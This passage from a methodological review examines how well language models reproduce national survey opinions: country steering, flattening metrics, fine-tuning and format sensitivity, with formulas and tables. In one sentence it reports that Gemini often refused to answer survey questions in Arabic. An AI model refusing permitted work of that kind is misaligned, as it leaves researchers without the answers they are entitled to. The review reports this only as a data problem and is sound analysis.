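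They rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, so that each country and each prompted model became a list of 180 numbers, and measured the Euclidean distance between lists. Their score was a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average distance between models and people}}{\text{average distance between people of different countries}}$$

The ratio was 6.14 with the hand-written prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues concluded that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than a model told to imitate it.

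### One answer against a national average

Models are at a disadvantage here, as in Libovický's comparisons between greedy answers and countries, because a single answer has to match one of the options, while a national average can fall between two. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, which would usually be identical, so a model's number is nearly always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Two national averages can be close together even if hardly any individual is close to either.

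A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries. If that describes the spread of national averages on a typical question, two countries typically differ by √2 × 0.114, or about 0.16. Dividing other typical errors by 0.16 gives the ratio that different respondents would get:

| Who answers | Typical error per question | Ratio |
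|---|---|---|
| Someone who always picks the option nearest the national average | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| One real resident, chosen at random | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Models with the optimised prompt | 0.31 | 1.94 |
| Someone who guesses at random | at least 0.37 | at least 2.3 |
| Models with the hand-written prompt | 0.99 | 6.14 |

The figure for a real resident assumes that people's answers have a standard deviation of about 0.8 steps, as in the invented four-option question used earlier to compare scores. If people disagree a little more than that, a real Egyptian would represent Egypt no better than the models did with the optimised prompt. The single-answer format could therefore account for much of the 1.94. It doesn't account for all of it, because a model could have scored 0.6 by picking the option nearest each country's average.

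The format can't explain the 6.14. An error of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean that, on almost every question, the models chose one end of the scale and nearly everyone in each country chose the other. Even if 0.114 is itself the typical difference between two countries, the error comes to 0.70, almost twice that of random guessing. A mistake in scaling or coding the answers seems a more likely cause than models ignoring the country. Khan and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers can check, but until someone does, the 6.14 is weak evidence about steering.

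### Role, user or forecast

Wedgwood and colleagues' study, from July 2026, compared each model answer with the full response distribution instead of the average. They tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico, and collected 21,008 responses. They used the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones, both scaled from 0 to 1. The score is the improvement over the model's answer to the English question with no country named:

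$$\text{improvement} = d(\text{default}, \text{people}) - d(\text{prompted}, \text{people})$$

| Model | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Forecast someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The default distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so the best improvements removed about a fifth of the distance. That fraction understates the improvements, because a single answer can't match a divided population. In the invented four-option question, even the best single answer is 0.2 away from the human distribution. GPT-5.4's forecasts cut its distance from 0.343 to 0.270. If 0.2 were also the minimum across these 101 questions, that would be about half of the possible reduction.

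In all 13 combinations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better when asked for a forecast than when asked to play a role, but Claude did so in only 7. Gemini gave usable forecasts for only 79% of questions, partly because it often refused to answer in Arabic. Every prompt ended by telling the model to pick the option that best matched "your view", which contradicts a request to forecast someone else's view and may have weakened the effect.

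The gains were largest for countries far from the models' defaults, as in Tao and colleagues' results. Jordan improved most for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, forecasting improved the fit by 0.114 on average in the three Arab countries, compared with 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's answers moved away from those of Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Jais, a small model built for Arabic, moved away from the Arab countries by 0.022 on average when forecasting, so specialising in a language doesn't guarantee that a model can forecast its speakers' opinions.

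The gains also varied by topic and were clearest on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways. Questions about trust in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and did not reproduce the unusually high trust that people report in China. Testing a country prompt only on religion would therefore make it look far more effective than it is.

### Personas built from real answers

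When a prompt gives only a country's name, the model has to infer what people there value. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, supplied those values directly. They sampled real respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map into short sentences beginning with "You". Twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, then answered 35 other survey questions as each of these people. The researchers recorded the probability of every answer option and averaged these probabilities across each country's personas.

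The study covered ten countries, nine of them at the outer edge of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. It scored each prompt by mean absolute error, the absolute difference between the predicted and real national averages as a share of the scale's length, averaged over the questions. Value personas had a lower error than country prompts and demographic profiles for most pairs of model and country. The gains were largest for countries where the other prompts did poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality improved demographic profiles a lot but value personas only a little.

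The predicted answers still varied less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out but usually also moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is that option's position on the scale, $T$ is the temperature, and $\beta$ is whatever value keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives three options 1%, 81% and 18%, an average of 2.17. A temperature of 2 alone changes these to 7%, 63% and 30% and raises the average to 2.23. With the correction, they become about 9%, 65% and 26%. The average stays at 2.17 and the variance nearly doubles. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones.

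This is good evidence that models can follow a detailed description of someone's values, but much weaker evidence of what they know about Ghana. Each persona includes a Ghanaian's real answers to ten questions, and some test questions are closely related to those ten. A model that is told how important God is to someone can much more easily predict how important religion is to them. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same ten answers would be a useful baseline. The method also needs survey data from the country, so it can't replace a survey where none exists.

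### Saudi and American personas in two languages

Asseri and Asseri (September 2026) compared JEV's Saudi and American personas on Hofstede's questionnaire to test whether the gap between the two countries' personas has the right size and direction. They used 12 personas per country, matched on age and sex, with eight request formats and 30 repetitions. They collected 288,000 answers, including those given without a persona.

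In the format that JEV's developer recommends, the English results were:

| Saudi score minus American score | JEV | Hofstede |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 |

With $d$ for JEV's six differences and $h$ for Hofstede's, they calculated two scores:

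$$\text{share covered} = \frac{d \cdot h}{\|h\|^2} \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \frac{\|d - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

The share covered measures how far JEV's answers moved in the published direction. It was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic. The discrepancy also counts movement in wrong directions. It would be 0% for a perfect match and 100% for a model whose Saudi and American answers were identical. JEV's discrepancy was 62% in English and 60% in Arabic. Although the Arabic answers covered less of the gap, their discrepancy was no higher because they had smaller errors in other directions.

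Much of the discrepancy comes from long-term orientation, where JEV put the two countries in the wrong order. Hofstede's measure may be partly responsible, since his questionnaire reproduces the published scores poorly. However, a separate Saudi survey also found Saudi Arabia about level with the United States on this dimension, and JEV's discrepancy from that survey was 69%.

Longer descriptions made the national difference smaller. In English, JEV covered 96% of the gap when the persona gave only a country, and 85% when it added both age and sex. In Arabic, the share fell from 81% to 57%. Changing a persona from young to old moved the answers about as much as changing its nationality. Adding demographic detail to make a simulated Saudi more realistic may therefore make the answers less recognisably Saudi. Asking the model to forecast what a described respondent would choose gave the lowest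 Arabic share of any format, 42%, so the advantage Wedgwood and colleagues found for forecasting may not carry over to other models and questionnaires.

### What is left of the claim

The claim that models can't be steered is wrong if taken literally. Role and forecast prompts brought all four of Wedgwood and colleagues' models closer to the named countries on average, and JEV's Saudi–American gap was broadly in the right direction in all eight formats. Khan and colleagues more carefully wrote that steering does not hold in general but may work in specific circumstances. The newer studies suggest that those circumstances include countries far from a model's default and subjects on which national differences are well known. They give no reason to rely on a country prompt for Finland, or for questions about trust in the courts.

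None of the three newer studies tested whether people from another country are a better stand-in for a country's population than a prompted model. A fair test would compare distributions with distributions. For example, it could measure how far the model's predicted percentages for Egypt are from Egypt's actual survey percentages, and how far Jordan's survey percentages are from those same Egyptian figures. If Jordan's are closer, a researcher without Egyptian data would do better to use Jordan's survey than to ask the model.

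## Whether differences between countries survive

A model can score well on every country and still give nearly the same answers for all of them. Suppose people in three invented countries answer a yes-or-no question, and four models predict the share who say yes:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 60% | |
| Flat model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7 points |
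| Exaggerating model | 30% | 50% | 70% | 6.7 points |
| Shifted model | 55% | 65% | 75% | 15 points |
| Reversed model | 60% | 50% | 40% | 13.3 points |

Flattening means a model's answers differ less between countries than the real populations' answers do, and caricature means they differ more. The flat model gives the same answers for every country and the exaggerating model caricatures, yet they tie for the best score, with identical average errors. The shifted model gets the differences between countries exactly right but scores worst.

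### Divergence from the average country

Chae, Choi and colleagues designed a score to detect both distortions, which they introduced in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* in September 2026. For each question, they average the countries' response distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then measure how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, and take the mean over all countries and questions:

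$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{c \in C} JS(p_{c,q}, \bar{p}_q) \qquad CDP = \frac{CD_{\text{model}}}{CD_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $p_{c,q}$ is country $c$'s response distribution on question $q$, $\bar{p}_q$ is the average over the countries, and $|Q|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of questions and countries. A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and a CDP above 100% indicates caricature.

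In the invented example, CDP is 0% for the flat model, 111% for the shifted model and about 415% for the exaggerating model. The exaggerating model only doubled the gaps between countries, but its CDP is above 400% because the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with roughly the square of the gap when differences are small. The square root of CDP is therefore a better guide to the size of the gaps.

To test the score, Chae and colleagues altered real answers to six World Values Survey questions from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. When they moved each country's distribution 20% of the way towards the six-country average, CDP fell to 62%, but the altered answers were only 0.001 bits from the originals. That is about 0.5% of the typical distance between their language models' answers and people's. Giving all six countries identical answers moved them only 0.022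 bits from the originals, or 9% of the typical distance. Widening the gaps between countries by half raised CDP to 254% and moved the answers by about 4% of the typical distance.

These increases look tiny partly because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is barely affected by small differences. Removing 20% of the differences between countries increased the Wasserstein distance by 0.07 scale steps, and removing all of them increased it by 0.34. One of the models that best matched people was 0.49 steps away from them, so 0.34 is not negligible. A researcher using the Wasserstein distance would more easily notice that all the differences had disappeared, but couldn't distinguish this from any other error of the same size.

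### Flattening and caricature in four models

Chae and colleagues then had four fairly small models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B, simulate 300 respondents per country. The models answered the six survey questions for the same six countries, and a 50-item personality test for Argentina, Australia and India. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What it describes | CDP |
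|---|---|---|
| Country prompt | Country of birth and residence only | 184–501% |
| Short persona | A one-line character, expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed persona | Demographics, personality, beliefs, social life and habits | 14–59% |

The detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from people in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven. They also shrank the differences between countries the most in all eight, so a researcher who chose a prompt by either score would usually have picked the one that lost the most of those differences. Taking square roots gives gaps between countries that were roughly 37 to 77% of their real width with detailed personas, and 1.4 to 2.2 times their real width with country prompts.

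The personas may have caused much of the flattening. A program drew their attributes from the same fixed list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Australians had much the same mix of religions and political leanings. A model that followed these descriptions faithfully would make the two countries too similar.

The true flattening may be even stronger than the scores indicate, because chance also makes countries look different. Even if a model had the same answer probabilities for every country, random variation among 300 respondents could add up to about 0.0016 bits on a five-option question, which is a third of the human divergence on the personality test. With detailed personas, three of the four models had a CDP of 31 to 35% on this test, so they may have preserved hardly any real differences.

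The high scores for country prompts are also ambiguous. All 300 simulated people in a country received the same prompt, so their answers probably piled up on one option. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another say yes, and a model always gives each country's most common answer. The simulated shares are then 0% and 100%, and the CDP is over 4,000%, although the model may encode no exaggerated difference between the countries and only omit the disagreement within each one. Reporting the variance of answers within countries alongside CDP would help to distinguish this omission from stereotyping.

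Studies that compare averages instead of whole distributions mostly find that models understate the differences between countries when the prompt names a country. Abels and colleagues found that models answering as a "typical person" from a country consistently fell short of its position on the cultural map. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, the models' Hofstede scores for 20 countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) measured differences in life satisfaction between countries after accounting for factors such as income and health. Among people, the country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0, and all four models substantially understated them, even though the prompts named the country.

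### Checking the order of the countries

The reversed model in the invented example has a CDP of exactly 100%, although it has swapped countries A and C. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP can miss this kind of error and suggest using a rank correlation or a distance that respects the order of the options, such as the Wasserstein distance. But putting the Wasserstein distance into the same formula wouldn't help here, because countries A and C are equally far from the average on opposite sides.

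A rank correlation does detect the swap. The researcher ranks the countries by their average answer, once for people and once for the model, and calculates

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference between country $c$'s two ranks and $N$ is the number of countries. The reversed model's ranks are off by 2, 0 and 2, so its correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. The exaggerating and shifted models both score 1, and the flat model has no order to score. Among six countries, about one random ranking in 20 reaches 0.77.

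A model can put countries in roughly the right order while greatly understating how much they differ. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared two small models from 2024 with European Social Survey data on 42 questions in 30 countries. For each question, Wang calculated the ordinary correlation between the simulated and real country averages. When the prompt gave only a respondent's age and gender, the median correlation for Qwen 2.5-7B was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. But the model's country averages had only 22% of the real spread.

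With full profiles, the same model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. The worst was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. Ten of the 11 used reversed scales, where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers. Wang then repeated 22 of the questions with the ends of the scale described in words. On reversed scales, naming the country had made the ranking worse when the prompt gave only numbers. With the descriptions, it improved the ranking on 8 of 10 questions, which shows that the model had mostly misread the scale rather than misjudged the countries.

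Wang also estimated each country's average from the surveys of its regional neighbours. This estimate was closer to the real average than the model's was on 41 of the 42 questions. It also ranked the countries at least as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the model with full profiles. Larger models may do better. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages for the 27 EU countries had correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 with the real averages on two outcomes.

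Everyday norms are harder even for much stronger models. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average acceptability rating of each of their 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies. The models' estimates showed 43 to 49% of the measured spread between societies. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and measured ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic.

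The human ratings came mostly from students rather than representative samples, but this seems unlikely to explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its correlations. Correcting for sampling noise raised the models' correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Flattening can make estimates more accurate when a model doesn't know the pattern well. Suppose the real spread between countries is 1, the model's spread is $s$, and the correlation is $r$. Ignoring any error in the overall average, the mean squared error is

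$$\text{error} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

which is lowest when $s = r$. GPT-5's average values were $s = 0.49$ and $r = 0.27$, which give an error of about 0.98. Giving every society the same rating would give 1, and stretching GPT-5's estimates to the full human spread would give 1.46. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that GPT-5 was barely better than a flat model, and that correcting the size of its differences without improving their pattern would make it much worse.

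### Fine-tuning raises alignment and lowers diversity

Developers often try to improve cultural alignment by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested how this affects differences between countries. The researchers fine-tuned six small models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. Each model then answered 31 questions while playing 80 other real respondents per country, given each person's country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status. In a second version of the test, the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data.

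They used soft accuracy for both of their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Alignment is the soft accuracy between the model's answer and the real respondent's answer. Diversity is 100 minus the soft accuracy between the model's own answers for people from different countries:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
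| Answers matching the most common human choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell below 11. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to majority anchoring, in which a model learns to give the most common human answer to almost everyone, including people whose group answers differently. This raises the average score because the majority is large, but it worsens the fit for everyone else.

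The models clearly settled on one option, but there is weaker evidence that it was the most common human answer. A fully anchored model would match that answer 100% of the time. Fine-tuned Gemma 2 used 1.07 options per question but matched it 48% of the time. When asked how often they attended religious services, most fine-tuned models favoured the most common human answer, but Qwen3, trained without American and Australian data, mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen.

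On ordered scales, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may instead choose a safe option close to everyone else's answers. Asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", although 54% of people had answered "trust somewhat". Always answering "trust somewhat" would have been safer, with a soft accuracy of 0.79 against the reported human answers, compared with 0.74 for "do not trust very much". *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the median is the best single answer when the penalty is the absolute size of the error, and here the median is "trust somewhat". The training data may explain the models' choice better, since the researchers had deliberately selected varied answers, and the most common answer among those may have differed from the population's.

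### How much of the contrast comes from the test

As in the earlier four-option example, soft accuracy rewards a model for ignoring disagreement, and here we can estimate by how much. The human diversity of 37.9 means that a random person's answers have a soft accuracy of 62.1 against those of people from other countries. A model that gave the single best answer to each question, regardless of country, would score at least that. Mistral scored 69.9 after fine-tuning without American and Australian data, so at most about 8 points of its score required any knowledge of who was answering.

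The same problem affects scores based on exact matches. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested models on six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. Always giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, was right 52.6% of the time. GPT-4o, given a description of each respondent's values, was right 52.8% of the time.

The human benchmark of 37.9 also mixes differences between countries with disagreement inside them. Suppose again that 40% of one country and 60% of another say yes. Two people from different countries disagree 52% of the time and two people from the same country disagree 48% of the time, so only 4 points come from the difference between the countries. A model that answered at random for both would score 50 on diversity without distinguishing them. Subtracting the average disagreement within countries would give a much better measure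 of whether national differences survive.

Zhang and colleagues also took one answer per persona at a temperature of zero. This makes low diversity likely, because even a model that knows the true percentages would give only the most common answer for each persona. Ziaei estimated that even an ideal predictor giving one answer per description would keep only about 31% of the standard deviation within countries. If that applied to Zhang and colleagues' data, the 37.9 would shrink to about 12, plus something for real differences between countries. The best fine-tuned models score about 10, so their shortfall would then look much smaller.

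The format can't explain the whole fall, because the models scored 17.5 to 31.2 in the same format before fine-tuning. Some of that earlier variety was probably noise, since the models were also less accurate then. But Ziaei found a loss of variety that single answers can't fully explain. Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned on survey answers, kept 11% of the spread within Nigeria, where an ideal predictor would have kept 31%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never justifiable" (1 on the scale) for every respondent in every country, while the average human answer in Kenya was 3.44.

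Training on whole response distributions avoids the problem of single answers but doesn't by itself restore national differences. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. All seven models' predictions still varied less between countries than people's answers do. In the two Llama 3 models whose differences they examined, training slightly increased the variation between countries in the base version and reduced it in the instruction-tuned version.

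Cao, Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong country in each prompt. For the instruction-following version of Llama 3, training raised the average fit from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. With the wrong country, the trained model still scored 0.786. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer surveys rather than how answers differ between countries.

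## How much results change when the test changes slightly

A cultural alignment score is only useful if it stays about the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answer options. Khan and colleagues tested several such changes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all five.

### Reversed options and number-only answers

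The first test used the same 180 four-point questions as the steering experiment, but without a country prompt. One change reversed the order of the options, so option 1 for "How important is religion in your life?" became "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". The other change was whether the model replied with the option's number or its full text.

Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the effect of each change as

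$$\text{effect} = |w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average answers in the two formats and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each format's share of the answers. They compared the effects with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on these questions. The effects often exceeded it, and the paper concludes that superficial changes of format can matter more than real differences between countries.

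On a four-point scale scored from 0 to 1, one step is 0.33, so the average moves by about 0.11 if a third of the answers shift one step in the same direction. But with equal numbers of answers in each format, both weights are 0.5 and the formula gives half the difference between the averages. If the researchers applied it as printed, an effect of 0.114 means that the average moved by 0.228, so the answers are even less stable than the reported effect suggests.

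A large shift in the average doesn't show how much a model's fit to a country changes. A pull towards the first option moves all the answers the same way along the list, but countries differ in one direction on some questions and in the other direction on others. When Kabir and colleagues reversed the scale, the average soft score in English hardly changed, though individual scores moved a lot.

The result for reversed options also depends on whether the researchers converted the reversed numbers back before comparing answers. If they didn't, a model that always chose "Very important" would seem to have jumped from one end of the scale to the other. There is no direct sign of this mistake, but the same paper's steering test reports an implausible ratio of 6.14, so it is worth checking the released data. Switching from numbers to text carries much less risk of this mistake.

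### A hiring task with four variations

Khan and colleagues then looked for the same instability in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models rated the letters under these variations:

| Variation | Versions |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Choose between two letters, or rate each separately |
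| Scale length | Four, five or six points |
| Role | Hiring manager, job applicant or career coach |
| Reasoning | Rating only, or a rating with two or three sentences of reasons |

The effects were as follows, with an asterisk where they were significant at the 5% level:

| Dimension | Comparison | Scale length | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
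| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Every variation significantly changed the ratings on at least three dimensions. The sizes of these changes are harder to interpret. With equal weights, the formula can't give more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 0.770 must come from a longer scale or unequal weights. The columns for scale length and role use a different measure, the standard deviation of the average ratings, so they aren't comparable with the other two columns.

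Khan and colleagues describe these variations as not changing the meaning of the task, but three of them arguably do:

- **Role.** The hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", and the other two roles have no such phrase. It could reasonably favour a forward-looking letter, and long-term orientation is where the role mattered most.
- **Scale length.** "Very likely" is the top option on the four-point and five-point scales but the second-highest on the six-point scale, where it counts as 0.8 instead of 1. A model that always answered "Very likely" would seem to have changed its rating.
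- **Reasoning.** The prompt told models to give their reasons before the rating, but its template put the rating first. It's therefore unclear whether the reasons came early enough to influence the rating.

Switching between comparing two letters and rating each separately is the cleanest of the four changes, and its effects were mostly small. Because the task has no human answers to compare with, it shows that models' ratings are unstable but not that their fit to any country is unstable. A model might also prefer one letter in a pair because GPT-4o wrote it better, regardless of its cultural tone.

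### People's answers shift too

Khan and colleagues chose these changes because similar ones affect people. They cite research showing that people judge two options differently side by side than separately, that having to give reasons can change a judgement, and that the design of a rating scale influences the ratings. Sensitivity to format therefore doesn't by itself make models unlike people. Nobody gave people the same cover letters or the same 180 reversed questions, so the experiments can't show whether models are more sensitive than people.

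Format effects distort comparisons between groups of people less than comparisons between people and models. If Egyptians and Americans both favour the first option by 3 percentage points, the difference between the countries stays the same. But if a model favours it by 20 points, the format accounts for 17 points of the model's distance from either country.

Researchers can ask each question with the answer options in both orders and average the answers. This removes a constant bias towards one position, but a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly in the middle, just like a model with no preference.

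### A ranking of lives that disappeared

Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns an earlier finding about the value of human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a numerical value, or utility, to every outcome:

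$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. To compare different numbers of lives, the paper fitted a curve for each country, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of people saved. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

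An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a fairly weak preference. If two countries have the same $a$ but their values of $b$ differ by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$. Suppose that for a hypothetical model $a$ is 0.2, $\Delta b$ is 0.46 and each variance is 0.5. The exchange rate is then about ten to one, but the model picks the favoured country only 68% of the time when the number of lives is the same for both. The rate is high because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

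Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, using the same 11 countries. They tried every pair in both orders, three times each. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

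### Was the ranking real?

Khan and colleagues read the ranking as largely a product of the test's forced-choice format. When a model has to pick someone, its choice is little evidence of what it would do if it didn't have to. On this reading, it is a mistake to call the ranking a deeply ingrained bias in the model.

The other reading is that the neutral option hides a weak preference. "No preference" is the socially acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more, and a model may have learned to give it even if it favors some countries when forced to choose. GPT-4o's forced answers did not average out to equal scores for all countries, as they should have if it had been completely indifferent.

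Mazeika and colleagues report evidence that GPT-4o can express indifference even in a forced choice. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, which averages out to no preference. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. A constant bias towards "A" that only a strong preference could overcome would produce the same behaviour. In either case, an uneven ranking after averaging both orders suggests that something other than position influenced the choices.

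A model's choices can be predictable without reflecting a view about the worth of lives. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50% for random answers. The choices are therefore not pure noise, but a model that always picked the country that comes first in the alphabet would be even more predictable. A model might also favour people from poorer countries because it associates them with greater need. The question leaves open whether the other person dies, so the model might not be treating it as a choice between two lives.

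Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide some support for both readings in *Mind the Gap* (not the study of Asian public opinion with the same short title). They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and creativity, with "Equal preference" and "Depends" as extra options. The models chose one of the neutral options in 48 to 100% of comparisons, so forcing a choice must often produce a preference that a model wouldn't otherwise state.

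But ranking values using only the choices that models made despite having a neutral option usually improved the match with their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when the dilemmas also had neutral options, because too few clear choices remained.

Newer models still rank nationalities when forced to choose between them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 89 to 95% of held-out choices about countries. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. The outcomes included political policies and saving the lives of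 people of a given nationality or religion, or of animals of a given species. Some ranked high in the model's own forced choices and others ranked low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, they preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the test could detect better work. Models therefore don't seem to work harder for outcomes they rank higher. The rankings could still matter when a model has to choose, for example if someone asks it to rank aid applications from different countries and doesn't allow ties.

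GPT-4o's ranking is best described as a tendency that appears when the model is forced to choose. A survey that offers only forced choices can't distinguish this tendency from a strong opinion, so researchers should run the survey both with and without a neutral option and report how often the model chose that option.

### Noise and signal on the cultural map

In an August 2026 study, Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability separately for each model and question. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). They used 30 prompt wordings, combining each of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The combative prompts asked for direct,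 frank answers. They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to measure how much answers varied through random sampling alone.

The ratio outlined earlier, which they call the noise-to-signal ratio, is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers across the ten repeats, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. One question asks whether the respondent has signed a petition, might do so or never would. For GPT-4o-mini, the three values were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.54, so the ratio is (0.52 + 0.45) / 0.54, or about 1.8. Its answers to this question varied more than the models differed from one another.

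The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers, and its median was 0.87. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the index of independence in children had a median of 0.

Much of this noise comes from the small models, which exceeded 1 in 40 of 87 pairs, compared with 9 of 30 for the three larger models. Size explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in the study, exceeded 1 on one question, but its figures are minimums because the researchers ran it with settings that removed random variation from sampling.

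Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. In that case the squares add up, and the petition example becomes

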